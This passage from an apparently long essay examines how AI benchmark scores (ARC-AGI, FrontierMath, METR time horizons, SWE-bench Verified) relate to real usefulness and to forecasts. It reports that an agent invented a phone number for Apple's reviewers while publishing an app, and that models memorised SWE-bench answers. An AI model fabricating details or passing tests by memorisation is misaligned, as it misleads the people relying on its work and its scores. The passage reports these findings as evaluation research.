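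The 87.5% and 3% scores come from different models, so they can't be compared directly. OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April was not the one ARC Prize had tested in December. At its medium setting, the released model scored 53% on the first test and about 3% on the second, which is still a very large drop for puzzles in the same format.

Small systems also did well on the first test. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and no earlier training on text. It scored 45% on the first test, slightly more than the released version of o3 at its low setting. Few people would expect the two systems to do equally well on other tasks. By late 2024, a large collection of small contest programs could together solve 81% of the first test's hidden puzzles. On the second test, the tiny network scored 8%, and the winning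 contest entry of 2025 scored 24%.

Scores on the second test then rose fast. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 31% in late 2025. A harness from the company Poetiq raised that to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. By February 2026 the best score was over 84%.

Chollet and colleagues doubt that reasoning explains all of this. ARC files store colours as numbers, and a Gemini 3 model they tested wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Their instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model must have learned the code from its training data. They can't tell how much this helped. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could go much further by having a model invent puzzles in the same style, try to solve them, and train on the solutions that a program confirms are correct. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of that style would be new to the model.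 Its success would then predict success on more ARC puzzles but very little else.

For the third test, ARC Prize therefore made the hidden games different from the 25 public ones. When the test launched in March 2026, Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. In September, Astra reached 62.7% in the Standard harness.

### What an ARC-AGI-3 point is worth

These percentages depend on how many moves a system needs compared with humans, so they are not shares of games solved. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human number of moves by the system's number and squares the result, so a system that needs ten times as many moves gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the game's score.

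Very different performances can therefore produce the same score. A system could score 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more moves than the human baseline, or by failing more than a third of the games and playing the rest as efficiently as people. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could have scored 7.8% by finishing every level with 3.6 times as many moves as the baseline, or by rarely getting past the first level. So Astra's eight times higher score doesn't mean it is eight times as good at working out unfamiliar games.

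Astra reached 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness because it no longer had to reconstruct its thinking from its notes at every move. ARC Prize found that, on games Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

The Standard harness probably measured both how well Astra took notes and how well it worked out the games. The adapter's features are general ones that OpenAI provides for long tasks of any kind, so the 99.9% score is better evidence of how Astra would do on other work than a score from a harness built for particular games.

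ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even on levels they could finish. But Astra, using the adapter, needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a system that works out the rules then plays about as efficiently as a person. If so, a modest improvement in working out rules can turn many near-zero scores into full marks, which would help explain why scores on the third test rose so suddenly.

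### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When it came out in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Astra later solved the last remaining problem that no AI system had solved.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key makes a problem impossible to get right, so the early systems may have been better than they looked. But this can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been only about 9% on the rest.

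On the scale of Ho and colleagues, going from 5% to 97.6% means raising α × (C − D) by 6.6. At 0.55 units a year, capability would have grown by about 0.64 in those fourteen months, so the slope α would have to be around 10. Either the Tier 4 problems were very similar in difficulty, or mathematical ability grew faster than general ability. I suspect both are partly true, since Chollet and colleagues would expect systems to learn problems with checkable answers quickly.

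In one run with a fixed budget, AI solved only 2 of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Unlike the Tier 4 problems, which had known answers, these had never been solved, and some may need methods that don't exist yet. A larger budget might have changed the result, and the best systems also scored about 3% when first tested on ARC-AGI-2, so the low score is better evidence of what present systems can do than of how long the problems will remain unsolved.

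### What happened to the harder versions

| Harder test | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 3% (April 2025) | over 84% (February 2026) | 10 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, corrected set (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 6 months |

In each row, systems that had done well on easier material failed almost completely at first, and their successors did well within about a year. WinoGrande lasted about two years after models mastered the original pronoun test. In April 2025, o3 couldn't reason well enough for the second ARC test. But its low score was very little evidence of how fast the next models would improve, so anyone who concluded from it that the test would stay hard for many years was wrong.

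Given this record, a forecaster should expect AI systems to solve the next ARC test quickly too. The record is weaker evidence about target tasks, because test builders pick tasks that are just beyond current systems but that people can do or check fairly easily. We also tend to remember the benchmarks that were solved, because a benchmark with no progress for ten years attracts little attention.

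Developers also began trying to raise scores on these tests in particular. ARC Prize offered more than a million dollars in prizes in 2024, and by the end of 2025 four leading laboratories were reporting ARC scores for new models. Few target tasks get that much attention from the people who train the models. Finally, the three rows are not independent, because Astra produced the later score in two of them, so one very good model accounts for much of the pattern.

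The record is most useful for a target task that shares the features that mattered in these tests. A system could attempt the tests thousands of times at little cost and find out immediately whether it was right, and somebody was willing to pay for the attempts. Bookkeeping shares some of these features, since a program can check that the totals agree, but it is harder to check whether a particular dinner was a business expense.

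### Extrapolating by task length

METR's time horizon takes a different approach to harder tasks. Instead of comparing one test with the next, it orders tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, give the formula that METR fits to each model's successes and failures. In terms of odds, it is

odds of success = (h / t)^β

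where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls off with length. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, which is the 50% that defines the horizon.

If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. By the same formula, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80% of four-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. So a model with a horizon of two working days could still be too unreliable to work alone for an afternoon.

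In its original study, METR used 170 tasks, nearly all of them software tasks. It plotted the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fitted a straight line. The line fitted closely (R² = 0.98) and implied that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a revised set of tasks, METR found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

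Later results favour the faster trend. METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of just over three and a half hours. Seven months later, the horizon would have been about seven hours if it had doubled every seven months, or 18 to 19 hours if it had doubled every 89 days. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos in March 2026 and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also corrected its method that month, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth, but that change is too small to make the results fit the slower trend.

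The current tasks can't be used to measure the trend much further. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable. This follows from the formula, in which a model's horizon depends on where it starts to fail. If a model solves every task, a larger h always fits the results better, so the data give only a lower limit. If it fails only two or three long tasks, the estimate depends on the peculiarities of those tasks.

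### A curve that levels off

Ge and colleagues argue that the same data fit an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Their curve passed its steepest point on 6 June 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they judged both curves by the measure they had used to fit their own. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives the newest models the most weight. METR minimised errors in the *logarithm* of the horizon, so mistaking one minute for two counts as much as mistaking four hours for eight.

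The limit implied by their simple curve has also proved too low. An S-shaped curve of this type is at half its maximum when it is steepest, which for this curve was June 2025. The best horizon then was probably no longer than the three and a half hours GPT-5 reached two months later, so the curve should level off at about seven hours or less. Mythos's result was more than twice that.

Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for what a model learns in its basic training and one for the reasoning that companies began to train into models in 2024. They prove that a product of such curves looks like exponential growth as long as new curves keep arriving, then flattens after the last one. Anyone who extends METR's line is therefore assuming that researchers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning was. Researchers may well do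 so, but the line itself is not evidence of whether they will.

This second model matches METR's original trend until about July 2026 and levels off afterwards. By then the best systems had already reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so only a set of longer tasks could show which forecast is more accurate.

Ho and colleagues offer some independent support for the trend. Their capability scale predicts the logarithm of METR's horizons quite well (R² = 0.85), better than most single benchmarks. The scale's growth of 0.55 a year corresponds to horizons doubling roughly every four months. But horizons and benchmark scores both rise with release date, so some of this agreement would appear even if they measured different things.

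### Whether successive tests make one trend

Measuring any long trend in AI requires more than one test, because tests become too easy for newer systems. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but instead audited whether the public records could support any such forecast. His sample covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026 and is not a complete list.

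He first looked at METR's own revision of its tasks, using the seven systems in his data that had horizons on both the old and new sets. When a horizon doubled on the old set, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, though with only seven systems the true factor could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6. The factor would have been 2 if the new tasks had lengthened or shortened every horizon by the same proportion. At 2.3, an analyst who added new readings to the end of the old series would turn a doubling time of seven months into one of 5.8 months, even though no system had improved faster.

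Costa also compared MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six systems that had taken both. A gap of 10 percentage points between two systems on MMLU became 13 on MMLU-Pro, so the new test seemed to spread systems further apart. But when the same scores were measured by the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, the gaps stayed almost the same. Progress from one test to the next can therefore look steady or accelerating depending on the unit the analyst picks.

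Progress has no natural unit. A five-point gain removes a tenth of the errors of a system that starts at 50%, but five-sixths of the errors of one that starts at 94%. Working time has the same problem, since going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may not be as hard for a machine as going from one-week to two-week tasks.

Costa found two more weaknesses in the record. The first affects forecasts based on how much computing companies use for training, which can only be tested on systems where both the computing and some measure of ability are known. Only seven systems in his sample had both a published estimate of training computing and a METR horizon. Most companies with closed models no longer publish the computing estimate, and none of the 35 open models had a METR horizon. The second weakness is that METR supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements he collected. Those 52 share tasks and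 methods, so a flaw in either could affect all of them at once, and their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent.

He proposes fixing the breaks between tests by running many more systems on both the old and the new version. With the overlaps he examined, testers could reliably detect only distortions of about 25%. He estimates that they would need 23 to 31 shared systems to detect a 10% distortion, chosen to cover the whole range from weak to strong.

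## From test scores to useful work

Even if every new test matched the old one perfectly, the resulting trend would only show how test scores changed. A company with a software bug wants to know whether it can use an AI system's fix and how much work its staff will still have to do. A system can be less useful than its score suggests even if it got that score without cheating. Software is the best field for studying this gap because researchers there have measured scores, asked the people who would have to maintain the code for their views, and tracked firms that adopted the tools.

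### What a test leaves out of the job

Freiesleben and Zezulka list the assumptions behind each step from a score to a broader conclusion. Anyone who treats a score as a measure of a whole kind of work assumes that the test's problem describes that work, that its items represent the work's variety, and that the marking rule reflects what counts as good work. Anyone who expects a similar score on related tests assumes that performance holds up when the problems change. Anyone who acts on the score, for example by giving the system a job, assumes that the real benefits justify the real costs and that there are no harmful side effects on the organisation.

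Ordinary features of benchmarks can break each of these assumptions:

| How the test differs from the job | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| The builders pick tasks that a program can mark | The items represent the variety of the work |
| The marking program checks only whether the result functions | The marking rule reflects good work |
| The instructions are clear and complete | The test's problem describes the work |
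| The test supplies context that a worker would have to find | Performance holds up when conditions change |
| Nobody has to maintain the result | Acting on the score makes sense given the real costs |
| Developers train systems on very similar tasks | Performance holds up on other problems |

A bookkeeping test would probably give the system every invoice, but on the job a bookkeeper has to notice when an invoice is missing and call the supplier, and may have to explain how they recorded it to an auditor two years later.

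Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a developer can train for any task specified precisely enough to mark, which can make scores too high. They add that scores can also be too low, because a capable system may fail because of a CAPTCHA, and testers who run hundreds of tasks can't spend thousands of dollars on each. So we can't tell from a test's design alone whether its scores overstate or understate real-world ability, or by how much.

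### What maintainers thought of passing code

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the AI system gets a user's bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, then writes a change to the code. The change passes if it satisfies automated tests that the system hasn't seen. In a real project, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, would read the change and decide whether to merge it into the official version.

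In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 and covered 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. They accepted each change or sent it back, and gave their main reason.

Maintainers disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. To account for this, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, the model would score 50%.

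On this adjusted scale, merge rates were about 24 percentage points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points below without the adjustment. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the code, and some didn't fix the reported problem.

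METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The study shows how wrong it would be to read a score of 60% as "solves 60% of real problems unaided", but it shows much less about what a developer could achieve by working with the model.

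The review was also somewhat artificial. The maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks they normally rely on, and they might have recognised some of the human changes. But METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models because maintainers normally expect contributors to write tests.

METR's earlier *Research Update*, from August 2025, gives an idea of how much work a rejected change still needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours each on average. The model passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its attempts and found that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed.

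The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish one of the passing changes, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. By that rough estimate, which is based on four attempts, the model had done about two-thirds of the work. Such a change adds nothing to a model's merge rate, so merge rates can understate how useful a model is to someone willing to finish the job.

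### Defects in SWE-bench Verified

The automatic tests also have faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

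These faults make models look worse than they are. They affect 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark, so a model that couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, it recalled release notes for a later version of the software, which named the parameter that the tests required. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

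OpenAI goes further and says that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software work. Its evidence doesn't quite establish this. The audit showed that models had memorised some problems, but not how much this had raised their scores. It also concerned the last few points below the ceiling, and the earlier rise in scores may have been mostly real.

The audit appears to conflict with a small check by METR, but the two used different samples. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. METR's maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 problems, taken from a pilot and a later check, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. Most of those attempts were probably wrong.

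Contamination doesn't explain the 24-point gap either. If a model remembers the original repair, maintainers should accept its answer about as often as they accepted the original. Memorised answers would therefore raise both the merge rate and the automated score, and both might be lower on new problems.

### Whether developers finish sooner

A model can save a developer time even if its code needs repair, but the repair may take longer than the time saved. METR ran a randomised trial to measure the net effect. From February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The result surprised METR and other experts because leading models could already solve 40%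 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. AI may have made no difference in either group, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

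METR believes these figures understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. Her true saving is 15%. If she keeps two of those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving on the remaining eight is only about 6%.

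METR had also cut the trial's pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" about how much the benefit has grown. Still, the 19% slowdown is a result about the tools of early 2025, not about AI in general.

### More code and a few more releases

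*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer merged. By April 2026 active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

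AI doesn't account for all of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers' output in the same months to remove company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods give average multipliers of only about 1.14 and 1.18, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. But those methods probably underestimate the effect if the benefit grows as people gain experience, which He and colleagues think happened.

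The typical change grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. But He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

The company's reviewers could not keep up. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap. Benchmark scores don't measure this kind of side effect on an organisation. It also makes the number of merged changes a less reliable measure of usefulness, because a merge is weaker evidence of quality when nobody has read the code carefully.

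Adopting AI raised output by 44% in parts of the codebase created since 2022, but by only 12% in older parts, where the effect was not clearly different from zero. METR studied old projects with strict standards, so maintainers of newer software might reject fewer changes.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at whether the extra code led to more finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched them with similar developers from a year earlier. For developers who adopted every kind of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, they estimate the following increases:

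| Measure | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The number of new apps also rose in most of the four online marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Users may need longer to find good new apps, or the additional apps may not be good. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry.

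Demirer and colleagues think human work such as reviewing and releasing code has become the bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage of production in which both inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here only to keep the arithmetic simple, this elasticity gives

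output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI-written code and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. If A rises without limit, output still rises by only 26%.

So a model could go from good to perfect on a code-writing benchmark and hardly affect the number of releases. The same formula also allows sudden gains if AI takes over some of the reviewing and testing, because code that was waiting for people can then be released. The company that He and colleagues studied had already handed over much of its reviewing to AI, though this doesn't mean the automated reviews were as good.

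### When the gap is only a delay

How a forecaster should treat the gap depends on how it changes as scores rise. When METR converted its results into time horizons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes according to the automatic tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers.

Suppose that usefulness always trails the score by the same factor k, and that the horizon on the tests doubles every d months. Usefulness today then equals the score from

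d × log₂(k) months ago.

Here k is 50/8, or 6.25, which is about 2.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, roughly the pace of recent estimates, the delay is about 11 months. A forecaster can keep using the benchmark trend and add about 11 months to each predicted date.

Comparing the models' release dates gives a similar answer without assuming a doubling time. On the automatic tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 4 minutes in June 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 31 minutes in February 2025. The best horizon must have passed 8 minutes between those dates, which is 7 to 15 months before Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 8 minutes when the maintainers judged its work.

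If usefulness grows more slowly than the score, the delay gets longer. When usefulness doubles every D months, the delay after t months is

d × log₂(k) + t × (1 − d/D).

If the horizon on the tests doubles every four months and the horizon according to maintainers doubles every, say, six, the delay between them grows by four months every year. After two years, the horizon on the tests would be 53 hours. The horizon according to maintainers would be about two hours, instead of the eight and a half or so it would reach by also doubling every four months. A system that can do a day's work to a maintainer's standard would then be three years away instead of two.

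Finally, a benchmark's scores might be unrelated to usefulness. A rise in the score would then be no evidence for or against any forecast about useful work (a likelihood ratio of 1), and forecasters would be right to ignore that benchmark entirely.

METR gives both horizons for all five models, from which we can calculate the factor k for each:

| Model | Horizon on automatic tests | Horizon according to maintainers | Factor |
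|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

These figures seem related. Among the four Claude models, the newest has the longest horizon by both measures and the oldest has the shortest. GPT-5, however, did well on the tests but wrote much worse code than the Claude models, so test scores may be a poor guide when comparing models from different companies.

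The factor isn't constant either, but the horizons are too uncertain to draw a firm conclusion from this. SWE-bench Verified has few long problems, so METR had to extrapolate well beyond most of the data. METR estimates that the horizon takes 9.8 months longer to double by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 158 months longer to two months shorter, which covers everything from almost no growth in usefulness to slightly faster growth than on the tests.

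METR also found that merge rates rose more slowly than automated scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year with a standard error of 5.5. When it left out GPT-5, which had not been the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, merge rates rose faster than scores.

A growing percentage-point gap between the benchmark score and the merge rate isn't good evidence that usefulness is falling further behind. If maintainers always reject half of the passing changes, then when the score rises from 40% to 80%, the merge rate rises from 20% to 40%, and the gap doubles from 20 to 40 points.

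The field studies offer a little more evidence that better models are more useful. METR's returning developers went from a slowdown to a probable speed-up in less than a year. Demirer and colleagues found that early users of Claude Code made many more commits when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. But commits come early in the process, before most of the bottlenecks. A study by He and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from other changes at their company. In their tests, a made-up release date seemed to matter as much as the real ones.

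The evidence therefore suggests that scores and usefulness are related, but it is much less clear whether the delay is constant or growing. METR's estimates slightly favour a growing delay, as does the weak-link explanation as long as people remain the bottleneck. A forecaster who began undecided should move only slightly towards that view, because the newest model METR's maintainers reviewed came out in September 2025, a year before Astra, and because METR thought in its 2025 study that documentation and code quality might be improving about as fast as the ability to pass tests, though from a lower starting point.

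### Tests closer to the job

Researchers can also test a system on something much closer to the target task. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation: the system attempts one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and experts read the record of what it did instead of relying on a single score.

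In the researchers' first such evaluation, an AI agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which included publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent succeeded, though a person had to step in once when it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The researchers also found that it had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which an automatic check of the finished app would probably have missed.

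The experiment cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on writing the app, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A programming benchmark would have tested only the ability to write the app.

Evaluations like this better meet the assumption that the test describes the work, but they lack the large random sample needed to generalise from a score. After one success in one attempt, the true success rate could still be as low as 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Measuring the rate to within ten percentage points could take nearly a hundred runs, which would cost about $100,000 at $1,000 each. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having its models write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, and a hundred repetitions would cost about $2 million.

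Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend these evaluations mainly for finding out what a system *can* do under favourable conditions. Such results can give early warning of abilities that may soon be cheap and common. They told Apple about their app four weeks before publishing, so it could prepare for a flood of automated submissions. The results are less useful for deciding whether to rely on a system every day or for ranking two models, because the same model may perform very differently on two runs.

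It also matters who runs the evaluation. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) noted that the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Simple operating systems are a common student project, so the agents might have copied one from the web. Rabanser and colleagues still count the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for a long time without getting stuck. But Google didn't say how many attempts it had needed, so readers can't tell how reliably the agents can do this.

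## Forecasts and bets made before the results

After a benchmark result comes in, few people remember exactly what they had expected, so it is hard to tell from later discussion whether they overreact or underreact to benchmarks. Forecasts that people wrote down beforehand, with probabilities and dates, are a better guide.

### Scores that rose faster than expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and about 52% by mid-2025. The best score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%, close to what they had expected three years later. On MMLU, the large set of exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the best system scored 67.5%.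 Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. They were too optimistic about a test of whether image recognition withstands deliberate tampering, where they expected 70.4% and the best system scored 66.6%.

A large error doesn't by itself show that people react too weakly to evidence, since their initial estimate may have been wrong. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence that they do. By conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster's current estimate should already include any revision she expects to make, so someone who has to revise upwards every year is probably revising too little each time.

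Steinhardt's contest gave forecasters a chance to correct themselves after their first miss, but only some had learned enough from it. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that in mid-2022 Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU a year later was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored far above the range Hypermind's forecasters thought likely. Their range for MATH did contain the outcome. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of users of another forecasting platform, Metaculus, were close on both tests.

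The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared specialists with superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
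| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave the medal a probability of 8.6%, close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. On each row, the specialists gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios favours the specialists by about 65 to 1, but that greatly overstates the evidence because the four results were not independent. Better language models produced all four, so anyone who had underestimated language models was bound to do badly on every row.

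The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in a survey from late 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

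A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one model does so grows with the number of models tested. The experts probably underestimated progress, but by less than "four years early" suggests.

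A later forecast by the same panel also looked too low within weeks. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey began, but on 8 May METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blogger's review of her own January predictions, reports that her forecast for the 50% horizon looked clearly too cautious by early March.

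Forecasters don't always underestimate, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom followed AI closely and expected it to advance fast. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a set of cybersecurity tasks (a median of 62%, against an actual 82%) and too high for SWE-bench Verified (88%, against 80.9%).

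### What an error about a benchmark leaves open

People who underestimated AI test scores are not necessarily underestimating what AI will do to jobs and science, because these are forecasts about different things. Participants in the 2022 tournament did not underestimate technological progress in general. The specialists, for example, expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far was also not associated with any particular view of long-term risks.

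The 2025 survey came close to testing the connection directly. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They predicted the year's benchmark results about as well as those who expected this later. Epoch AI explains that people can expect a later date without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks are weaker evidence of how close machines are to that point. When two groups predict the scores equally well, the scores are no evidence of which group is right about the date.

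The same people were wrong in both directions about the world outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

In 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Their average answer rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06. That change may be too small for a year in which test scores rose so much, or it may be right if the scores are weak evidence about AI's importance in 2040.

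### The radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that these networks would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Hinton had worked on the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and reading scans seemed similar to sorting photographs.

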